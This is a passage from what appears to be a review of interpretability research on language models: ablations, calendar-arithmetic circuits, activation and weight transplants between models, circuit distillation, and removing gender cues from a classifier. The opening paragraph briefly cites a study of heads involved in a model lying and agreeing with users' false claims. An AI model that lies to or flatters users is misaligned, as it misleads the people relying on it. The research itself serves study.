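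Compensation could explain why some ablations in large models have so little effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies 57 heads, of 5,120 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, involved in both lying and agreeing with a user's false claims. Replacing their outputs with averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads, but activation patching and removing a direction from the model's internal values did have an effect. The study attributes the failed ablation to redundant pathways. Size alone can't be the reason, since ablating 79 filter heads in a Llama model of the same size nearly stopped it from selecting items. The method of ablation may also matter. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other prompts led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

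Researchers can also easily blame a backup without evidence. When an intervention on a single layer had no effect, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) suggested that later layers had cancelled it out, but the intervention may have missed the mechanism. Researchers can check for a backup by removing a circuit and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, and found no strong, compact replacement in any of them. A backup spread over many more connections could still exist.

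### Using a predicate as a concept detector

A saved predicate can also help to classify text without changing the model's behaviour. To find out whether an internal vector h represents an animal or a vehicle, Sen Sharma and colleagues save a filter head's query from a prompt that asks for each category. They then compute

score for a category = (saved query) · (W · h)

where W is the matrix that the head uses to make keys. The category with the highest score wins. Researchers also use single neurons as detectors, but here one can make a new detector just by naming the category in a prompt.

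The method did well on 238 objects in 16 classes using only the strongest filter head. However, the researchers compared it only with a detector made from the model's own output vectors for the class names, not with a trained probe, which is the usual tool for this job. A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples of a model's internal values. Avoiding training may not save much, because *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) finds that trained probes need very few examples of the concept.

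Sen Sharma and colleagues also used the filter heads to spot false statements. They added a question to the end of a text asking which of its statements were false, and looked at where the heads attended. In a paragraph about the astronomer Carl Sagan, the heads picked out the sentence that credited him with writing *The God Delusion*. The paper gives a few such examples but no error rate, and it doesn't compare the method with reading the model's answer to the same question, which would be simpler and wouldn't require access to the attention heads.

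## Weekday and month arithmetic, with shared addition and swapped circuits

Calendar questions are a good test of whether knowing how a model represents something reveals how the model computes with it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. A circle suggests an obvious method for date arithmetic. If day d of a seven-day week sits at

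(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

then adding three days means turning by three sevenths of a full circle, and Sunday leads back to Monday automatically. Small transformers trained only on sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock, do work this way.

Engels and colleagues also tested the circles' causal role in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For questions such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the input day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation for these tasks.

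But a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic. GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right. The circle could instead come from patterns in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that this regularity alone produces a circle in simple word embeddings, which do no arithmetic.

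### Six months after August, by way of 14

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, rather than rotating around a circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes are a first clue that it does not answer month questions by rotating around a circle. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. Moving four months forward is the same rotation from November as from January, so a model that rotated should be equally accurate on both.

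To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues trained small sets of directions in the residual stream so that patching along them changed the answer in a predicted way. They could swap the starting month or the number of months separately just before the MLP in layer 18, and the result just after it. A circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25, so the model combines the two inputs before the circle appears there.

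They then patched between tasks to find out what the layer 18 result was:

- Patching from "6+8=" into a month question should produce February, whatever the question asked. This kind of patch gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks. On months it did about as well as the model does unaided.
- Patching from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should produce 14. Patches from months gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114) count as correct. They never made a month more likely.

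The second test also separated 9 from 21, although both stand for September. The model had therefore not yet taken away the extra 12.

Patching is useful for diagnosing errors. When Feucht and colleagues patched from month questions the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum came out 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the model could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June. A repair would often have to target that conversion, which they did not study.

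### Periods 2, 5 and 10

The sum has a circular representation too, but the circles suit decimal numbers and not the calendar. The model places a number n on several circles at once, each with its own period T, at the angle

360° × n / T

With period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 are all at 144°, because position on this circle depends only on the last digit. Longer periods separate them. With period 20, for example, 14 is at 252° and 4 is at 72°. The model uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, though the longest matter little for calendar questions because their sums are small.

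Periods 2 and 5 make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart, even though period 10 already fixes the last digit. For example, 13 and 14 are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, but 180° apart on the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

Those two neurons belong to a set of 28, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18, that perform most of the layer's computation of the sum. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with a particular period as the sum increases, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. The contributions from neurons that share a period add up to an arrow that points at roughly the correct angle.

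Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons by zeroing them, and then by zeroing all the other MLP neurons in the layer. The calendar results below are for questions that add no more than one full cycle.

| Task | Unaltered model | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18's MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
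| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Accuracy stays well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute. The ablation also can't disable month arithmetic alone, because it damages ordinary addition even more. The heads behind off-by-one addition had the same drawback.

Steering was more precise on average. The researchers trained linear readouts of the angles only on ordinary sums, then used the readouts' directions to overwrite the sum in calendar questions. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. Averaged over many prompts, the target answer became the most likely one on all the tasks. However, the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as large as the original, and results varied by prompt. Steering worked for most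 targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

Weekdays were the least tidy case. They have no standard numbering, and the patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5. Steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand the model's numbering. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

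None of this contradicts the intervention by Engels and colleagues. They moved the input day on its circle, at that day's own token, and later layers then used a different day. This shows that the model uses the circle to identify which day the question is about, but it doesn't show how the model adds to that day.

### Steering around the circle

Moving a vector around the circle can still be a good way to control the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average vectors at layer 28 of 32 for the seven possible answers. When they moved the vector along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the most likely answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday in order. When they moved it in a straight line instead, cutting across the middle of the circle,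 the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any day.

By layer 28, though, the model has already finished the sum and turned it back into a day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the steering in layer 2 of the same model and found that the output changed in steps rather than smoothly. It hardly moved near each day's position on the circle and changed quickly in between, as if only seven positions were meaningful.

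Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between the days on the circle represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the vector for Monday slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of about the same size. They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Moving around the circle would therefore be an ineffective way to adjust the predicted time.

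Days are separate things to begin with, so a truly continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

### Transplants between separate circuits

Feucht and colleagues found that several tasks use the same neurons. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) asked whether two tasks can use each other's computations when their circuits share few neurons. They gave Qwen2.5-7B nine kinds of cyclic task, which involved moving one or two steps forwards or backwards through sequences such as weekdays, months, musical notes and the files of a chessboard.

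Seven of the nine qualified. For each of these, the model answered well enough, its internal values formed a circle on new prompts, and a small set of MLP neurons in one layer preserved most of that layer's contribution. The researchers searched for each set of neurons separately. The median Jaccard index between two sets was low, at 0.122.

Suppose the target question asks for one month after May. The transplant then works like this:

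1. Run the target question normally and record the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones.
2. Run it again with the weekday circuit's neurons set to zero at the last token.
3. Run a weekday question that starts at about the same point in its cycle and makes the same move, such as one day after Wednesday. Copy the activations of the weekday neurons into the month question.

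The restoration score is the share of the lost margin that comes back:

R = (patched − ablated) / (full − ablated)

As an example with invented numbers, theampler margin is 4.0 for the full model and 1.0 for the ablated model. If the transplant from "one day after Wednesday" brings the margin to 3.1, then R = (3.1 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.70. If a transplant from "two days before Wednesday" brings it to 1.3, R is 0.10. A transplant that lowered the margin below 1.0 would give a negative R.

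In the real data, across 42 ordered pairs of tasks, donors that made the same move as the target restored 0.651 more than donors that made a different move (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). Both donors came from the same task and had the same kind of circular representation, so that representation alone can't explain the difference.

The detailed geometry did not help predict which transplants would work best. Desai and Pendharkar described how each circuit moves points around its circle and compared these movements between tasks. The similarity between movements had a correlation of only 0.031 with transfer strength.

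We can't tell from the 0.651 advantage over wrong-move donors what the transplanted activations carry. A donor with a different move also ends at a different point in its cycle, so the activations might carry the answer's position rather than the move. Desai and Pendharkar had a control that could separate these possibilities, a donor that makes the right move but starts half a cycle away. They also transplanted into random neurons. However, they report only the average advantage over all three controls, which was 0.252, so the average advantage over the other two must have been about 0.05. If the half-cycle donors did well, that supports the idea that the activations carry a move, but if the random neurons did well, the choice of circuit mattered little.

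The low overlap of 0.122 may understate how much the two tasks share. The transplants went into the donor task's neurons, and the analysis excluded examples in which zeroing those neurons barely affected the target, so the month task evidently depends on neurons outside its own listed circuit. Only three of the seven circuits still met the researchers' standard when the wording of the prompts changed.

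Nearly all the evidence comes from one model. Llama-3.1-8B produced ten usable comparisons, fewer than the researchers' minimum of 12. As a means of control, the transplant has the same limit as the GPT-2 repair. Choosing a suitable donor requires knowing the target question's starting day or month and how far to move from it, which is enough to work out the answer.

### A hidden state that can be read but not changed

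A hidden Markov model is a system that moves at random between states nobody can see and produces a visible symbol at each step. For example, a machine might switch between "working" and "faulty" and beep more often when faulty. To predict the next symbol well, an observer needs a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models long sequences of such symbols and looked for the belief in the models' internal values.

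They first reduced the residual stream to the few directions in which it varied most, then trained a linear readout to recover the correct belief from them. To test whether the model uses this information, they patched in values from a second sequence with a different belief. They patched in the whole vector, only the main directions, or only the smallest change that would alter the readout. A patch succeeded if the model's prediction changed to the one implied by the second sequence's belief.

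In Qwen3-1.7B, all three patches worked in most layers. The exception was the first three layers, on sequences where the model has to combine evidence over a long stretch. The belief was already easy to read there, but even replacing the whole vector failed. This isn't surprising, since later layers can still collect the evidence from earlier tokens.

In OLMo-2-1B, the readout recovered the belief accurately, but every patch failed, even replacing the whole vector. This may be partly because OLMo is worse at the task. If it doesn't turn its own belief into good predictions, giving it another sequence's belief won't produce them either. Whatever the reason, being able to read the belief did not make it possible to get the desired output by editing it.

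Dai and colleagues also tested a much simpler statistic in Qwen, based only on the latest symbol. It was easy to read in both kinds of sequence they compared. Patching it changed the predictions nearly as well as patching the belief when the latest symbol almost revealed the hidden state, but had practically no effect when the model needed a longer history. A quantity that is readable on both kinds of input can therefore be useful for control on only one of them.

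### From an accurate readout to a correction

Other studies have found this gap with different quantities. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models of balanced brackets. A readout can recover how deeply the brackets are nested, but removing the directions it reads has almost no effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a readout for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the features most closely aligned with the readout seldom changed the model's behaviour. Ablating features chosen partly by how active they were changed it 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often. A readout can therefore help to find features that control behaviour, but its own direction may not be the one to edit.

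The most practical test comes from medicine. *Interpretability without actionability* ran Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described something hazardous. The model flagged only 65 of those. A linear readout of its internal values ranked a hazardous message above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, which suggested that an intervention might recover many of the 79 missed cases.

The best method added a direction computed from the difference between detected and missed hazards. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. Raising 20 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards changed nothing. This is weak evidence against such features in general, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on only these 400 messages and it was not very sparse, with about 1,455 features active on each token.

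The readout's score may also overstate the model's ability to recognise emergencies. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A readout could score well partly by telling the physician's writing from the patients', and changing that signal would not help the model recognise an emergency.

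## Combining circuits and moving parts between models

If circuits are like engineered parts, researchers should be able to combine two of them to do a third task, or move one from one model to another. They have tried both. The activation transplants between calendar tasks lasted for one prompt and were done within one model. Most of the work below instead changes which parts of a model run, or overwrites its weights.

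### Joining two string-editing circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer with about 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or joining two. They then looked for a circuit for each operation by training a mask m over the model's activations. An entry of 1 keeps an activation, and an entry of 0 replaces it with its average over examples of that operation. The training minimised

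difference from the full model's output + λ‖m‖₁

where the second term penalises every activation the circuit keeps. As a check, they ran the method on transformers whose weights a compiler had written from known programs, and it picked out exactly the right neurons.

The circuits kept between 13% of the activations (for copying a string) and 39% (for joining two strings in reverse order). Most pairs of circuits shared 20 to 30% of their combined activations. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end shared more, about 40%. But overlap was a poor guide to whether one circuit could do another's task. The reversing circuit got only 1% of swaps right, while the circuit for repeating a string copied strings correctly 90% of the time, even though it contained less than half of the copying circuit.

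To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues took the union of their masks, which keeps an activation if either circuit keeps it. This is what happened with the circuits for repeating and reversing:

| Operation | Result for A B C D | Repeat circuit | Reverse circuit | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Echo | A B C D D | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D | 86% | 0% | 69% |
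| Reverse | D C B A | 12% | 96% | 10% |
| Swap | D B C A | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Shift | B C D A | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Neither circuit could echo on its own, but their union echoed correctly 78% of the time. In hindsight, this may be because an echo is a copy followed by the first symbol of the reversal. However, the union almost entirely lost the ability to reverse. Joining the circuits for swapping and reversing gave 33% accuracy on shifting, which is harder to explain. Mondorf and colleagues offer no rule for predicting which operation a union will perform.

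The full model could already echo almost perfectly, so the union uncovered an ability that masking had hidden. Getting the model to echo did not require changing it.

The circuits are also not fully self-contained. When the researchers set the excluded activations to zero instead of their averages, they found noticeably different circuits for the same operations, with overlaps between 19% and 54%. The order of a union also matters, because activations outside both circuits are set to their averages from the first circuit's operation. Large language models may be even harder to divide up, since Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers mostly share their components.

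### Merging 39 speech circuits

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) combined far more circuits. They found 39 circuits in HuBERT, a speech model. Each detects one English vowel or consonant in a recorded syllable. Simple unions of two vowel circuits did much worse than the same circuits running separately, for two reasons. Some circuits keep 2 or 3% of the weights and others keep 15 to 20%, so a union behaves like the denser of its two circuits. Also, a connection that one circuit needs can harm another.

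To solve this, they rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix at a time, accepting each merge only if no detector's score fell by more than 0.02. The merged circuits transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% for the separate ones. About 30% of the matrices were shared by all the sounds in a group, and nearly all the rest were shared by some of them.

None of the 39 circuits could transcribe a syllable alone, but much of the ability to do so comes from the program around them. Another circuit decides whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and the program puts the two detected sounds in that order. Merging the circuits barely reduced the share of weights in use, at least for vowels, where it fell from 1.13% to 1.10%. Accuracy on vowels was 81.8%, compared with 86.4% for the whole speech model. Circuits can evidently be combined, but here every join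 had to be tested.

### Copying weight matrices between Phi and Gemma models

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, moved parts from one language model to another with no training. Their modules are whole weight matrices from the attention and feed-forward layers, which is much coarser than a circuit. A matrix qualifies if the other model has one with the same name and shape. To choose among them, the researchers ran both models on the task and measured the average size of each module's output, a. The score is

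s = average of |a in the donor − a in the receiver|

They copied the K modules with the highest scores into the receiver, trying values of K from 8 to 128. The score shows where the two models differ most, but not whether that difference is related to the task.

They used two pairs of models. Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini are successive versions of a small Microsoft model, and Gemma-2-2B comes in a base version and one tuned to follow instructions. The test was 50 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with a limit on the length of the answer. Whichever model did better at a given limit became the donor. These are the results for the best K:

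| Token limit | Phi receiver | Phi donor | Phi after transplant | Gemma receiver | Gemma donor | Gemma after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6% | 8% | 12% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 64 | 16% | 20% | 20% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 128 | 16% | 30% | 26% | 6% | 22% | 10% |
| 256 | 34% | 34% | 36% | 6% | 36% | 12% |
| 512 | 36% | 40% | 40% | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Yoon and colleagues report that the transplant closed 300% of the gap between the Phi models at 32 tokens. With 50 questions, that means the receiver went from three correct answers to six, while the donor got four. They chose the best K on the same 50 questions, which favours settings that scored well by chance.

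The token limit makes the short-answer results hard to interpret. The prompt asked the models to solve each problem step by step, which is hard to do in 32 tokens, so the score may partly measure how soon a model gives its answer. The donor was Phi-3.5 at the 32- and 512-token limits and Phi-3 at 64 and 128. With higher limits, the Gemma transplant recovered only 20 to 33% of the gap.

The transplant also isn't very local. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers with four such matrices in each, so the 64 that worked best at 128 tokens are half of the total. For Gemma, 64 is about a third.

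The paper suggests using transplants to restore a skill quickly when an update has damaged it. But someone who still has the older model could send it the questions that need that skill, and in the Gemma pair this would have scored 12 to 24 points higher at the three longest limits. The experiments don't compare the transplants with randomly chosen modules or a fine-tuned model, and they test only mathematics, so we can't tell whether the choice of modules mattered or what the receiver lost.

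### Copying single heads and neurons

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with much smaller pieces and used causal tests to choose which ones to move. Using base models from the Llama family and their instruction-tuned versions, they computed a vector for following an instruction such as "answer in capital letters". They then copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time from the tuned model into the base model, and measured how closely the base model's internal state matched that vector. They scored each component by the share of the gap between the two models that it closed. Because there were so many neurons, they mostly used a fast approximation of this score.

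Activation patching often picked out different components. For the capital-letters instruction, ablating a few middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but copying those heads' weights into the base model restored little of it. Copying neurons from earlier layers restored much more. A head can be essential because it passes on a signal that other components create, so the components whose ablation does the most damage may be the wrong ones to copy.

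Copying the top 5% of components recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' performance on six kinds of instruction. The researchers could get a reliable vector only for those six, so the method may not work as well on others.

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B for different purposes. For each component, the model with the higher score contributed more of its weight changes. This experiment did measure other abilities. For the instruction and mathematics models, the results included these:

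| Model | Writing code | School maths | Following instructions | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model | 30.5 | 42.1 | 35.5 | 33.3 |
| Mathematics model | 14.0 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 30.0 |
| Plain average of the two | 20.7 | 61.8 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| WIDEN, another merging method | 24.4 | 66.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 |
| Merge using component scores | 22.6 | 64.1 | 37.9 | 37.7 |

The merged model beat both of its parents at school mathematics and at following instructions, so using the source model alone would have given worse results on both. Its score for writing code was about a quarter lower than the instruction model's. The component scores seem to help mainly with instructions, since plain averaging already gave most of the gain in mathematics. Sun and colleagues also drew their six instructions from the instruction-following benchmark used here. WIDEN did slightly better at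 combining code and mathematics models. A comparison with a single model fine-tuned on both kinds of data is still missing.

### Why a common origin matters

All of these transplants were between closely related models. An attention head reads from certain directions in the residual stream and writes to others, and those directions depend on the structure the rest of the model developed in training. Fine-tuning usually preserves most of that structure.

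Two versions of the same model from different points in training are about as closely related as models can be. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) copies the weights of a single head from late in training into an earlier version that was doing worse than chance on a task. In three models, this raised accuracy to between 69% and 89% and closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logit difference. The head worked on the earlier version's own internal values, so the improvement didn't come from copying in a finished answer.

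Models fine-tuned separately from the same base can also exchange parts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) swaps the outputs of three heads between models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. In all six pairings, the donor's outputs pushed the receiver in the same direction as the receiver's own outputs had. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) joins the middle layers of a model tuned on mathematics to the outer layers of one tuned on another language. Blending the layers at the joins had no clear benefit, perhaps because the fine-tuning was too short for the two models to diverge much.

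Parts do not transfer directly between models that were trained separately. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) replaces the vectors that Gemma-3-4B looks up for its input tokens with those of independently trained models. The researchers had to fit a map between the models' vector spaces, because without it Gemma performed at chance level. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) moves single layers or embeddings from a small model trained on stories into models trained on code. Only two of 360 comparisons showed a change in how well the models' internal values match recordings of brain activity. These comparisons did not measure task performance.

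Yoon and colleagues' compatibility check would miss this problem. Two models trained from scratch with the same architecture would pass it, because all their matrices have matching names and shapes.

A transplant between related models can also succeed without using the part that researchers understand. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patches activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Patching the circular representations, like those behind calendar arithmetic, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching along the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. The method requires running the fine-tuned model on every question, so one could simply use that model's answer.

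### Moving an ability to a smaller model takes training

When models differ in size, their weight matrices have different shapes and can't be copied directly. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, instead trained a smaller Llama-3 model to imitate a circuit in a larger one. The usual method, distillation, trains the small model only on the large one's outputs. They added a second term:

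loss = error on the teacher's answers + λ · Σ (1 − similarity of each pair of heads)

The similarity measure is based on whether two heads treat the same examples as alike, so the heads don't need a shared set of directions. The researchers ablated heads in both models and paired those whose removal had similar effects on accuracy.

One task was to keep track of which object is in which box. The 8-billion-parameter teacher got 85% right and the 3-billion-parameter student got 72%. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score to 78%, while circuit distillation raised it to 82% and updated only about 11% of the student's heads. When the heads were paired randomly, the student's score fell to 63%. Circuit distillation had a smaller advantage on questions about what a character in a story believes, where the student scored 65%, compared with 63% for ordinary distillation and 76% for the teacher.

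Of these methods, this one has been compared most fairly with ordinary training, and knowing the circuit does help somewhat. But the method requires a known circuit, full access to the teacher model, and a student model that can already do the task to some extent.

### Mapping a circuit onto a larger model

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, used measures of how much each component matters in Llama-3 1B to predict which components matter in Llama-3 3B. The method transfers only an explanation, which might show an engineer where to intervene. It moves no weights or activations between the models, so the larger model's abilities don't change.

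The small model has 528 heads and MLP layers and the large one has 700, so the researchers learned a table of weights W with 528 rows and 700 columns:

predicted scores in the large model = scores in the small model × W

To train W, they converted the predicted scores into mask values between 0 and 1. They ran the large model on a corrupted prompt and restored each component towards its normal value in proportion to its mask value. They adjusted W to recover the normal output while restoring as little as possible. The training did not use a correct circuit for the large model, and in the hardest test W had not been trained on the task in question either.

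They judged a predicted circuit by keeping more and more of its top components, measuring how much of the normal behaviour returned, and averaging the results over all circuit sizes. The table averages these scores over the tasks tested, using the component-scoring method that worked best overall for Llama. "Direct search" means scoring the large model's components without using the small one.

| Models | Untrained map | Mapped circuit, new task | Direct search |
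|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |

For the first pair, the mapped circuits did better than those from direct search. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because small models give cleaner signals. But direct search did unusually badly on Llama-3 3B, where it scored 0.26 for addition, about the same as an untrained map. Wherever direct search worked well, the mapped circuits scored far lower.

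GPT-2 gives a more pointed test, because Merullo and colleagues had found much the same circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 small. Direct search in the medium model scored 1.42 on that task. When the map from the small model had not been trained on the task, it scored 0.25, no better than an untrained map. Evidently, this method can fail to find a procedure in one model from its location in another, even when the two models use a similar procedure.

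Training W requires running the large model on thousands of prompts, so the method saves work only if people reuse W for many further tasks.

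## Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

A classifier can learn to rely on a spurious cue, which gives the right answers in training but is irrelevant to the task. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier meant to identify professions can learn to sort people by gender, and no training example will correct it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had a person judge which features inside such a classifier were irrelevant to the task, then removed them. Their method, SHIFT, only removes features, unlike the transplants between models.

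### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues built their circuits out of sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads or neurons. They rewrote an internal vector h as

h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + b + error

where each v is a feature's direction, each z is that feature's activation, b is a constant, and the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The sum equals h exactly, so replacing h with it leaves the model's output unchanged. The researchers can then ablate or patch any z as if it were a component of the model.

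They first tried this on grammar, where the model has to choose between forms such as "has" and "have" when other words separate the verb from its subject. About 100 features explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Explaining half took roughly 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison somewhat favors features, because their circuits also include error terms, each of which is a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted both models.

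### How a feature gets its score

The score is an estimate of how much worse the classifier would do without the feature:

effect = loss with z set to zero − loss with z as it is

The loss is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a feature that helps has a positive effect. Running the model again for every feature would take far too long. Marks and colleagues instead used the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. Because that rate can vary between zero and z, they averaged it over ten points along the way:

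estimated effect = −z × average gradient

For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and the average gradient is −0.3, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6. They added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a text, averaged the totals over many texts, and kept the features with the largest effects in either direction. The method can also score the connections between features, but SHIFT needs only the list of features.

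### What the judge sees

The texts came from Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict profession from a language model's internal values, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that relied entirely on gender would get 50% of the professions right on this test set.

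The circuit had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. For each feature, the researchers checked which passages in a large collection of general text activated it most and which words' logits it raised. They removed one feature that was active on words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept another that was active on "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse". Many features detected gendered names or pronouns. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant and set them to zero.

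They could then retrain the linear classifier, though not the language model, on the same male professors and female nurses. The table gives percentages on the balanced set. Accuracy on gender should be close to 50%, and "worst group" is accuracy on profession for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
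|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
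| Neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After removal and retraining, both classifiers did about as well on profession as classifiers trained on balanced data. Retraining could easily have made the classifiers rely on gender again, because gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. But their accuracy on gender stayed near 50%, so the removal must have left few traces of gender that they could easily use.

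In Gemma, removal alone worked much less well. It got rid of the reliance on gender but raised accuracy on profession only to 76%, and most of the improvement came from retraining.

### No labels that separate the two cues

SHIFT's main advantage is that, unlike most other methods, it needs no examples that break the correlation between gender and profession, such as male nurses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting classifiers, and all but one require labels for the unwanted cue as well as for the class. Such labels may not exist, and gender labels wouldn't help if every nurse in the data were a woman.

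Another advantage of SHIFT is that a person judges a few dozen features once, and the edited classifier then works on new biographies. The repair of Colored Objects in GPT-2 required someone to know the wrong answers to each question.

Marks and colleagues did use the balanced set once, to choose which of Gemma's layers to build the classifier on. Classifiers built on many of the layers did equally well on the training task, so the researchers picked the layer whose classifier did worst on the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement. The Gemma classifier therefore starts out worse than a typical user's might.

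In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained their own Gemma-2-2B classifier on male professors and female nurses. It relied mainly on profession, which it predicted with 86% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 64% for gender. To have a substantial cue to remove, they removed the profession features instead of the gender features, which raised accuracy on gender to as much as 83%. The procedure can remove either cue, so the result depends on which one the judge decides is unwanted.

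### Simpler ways to remove gender

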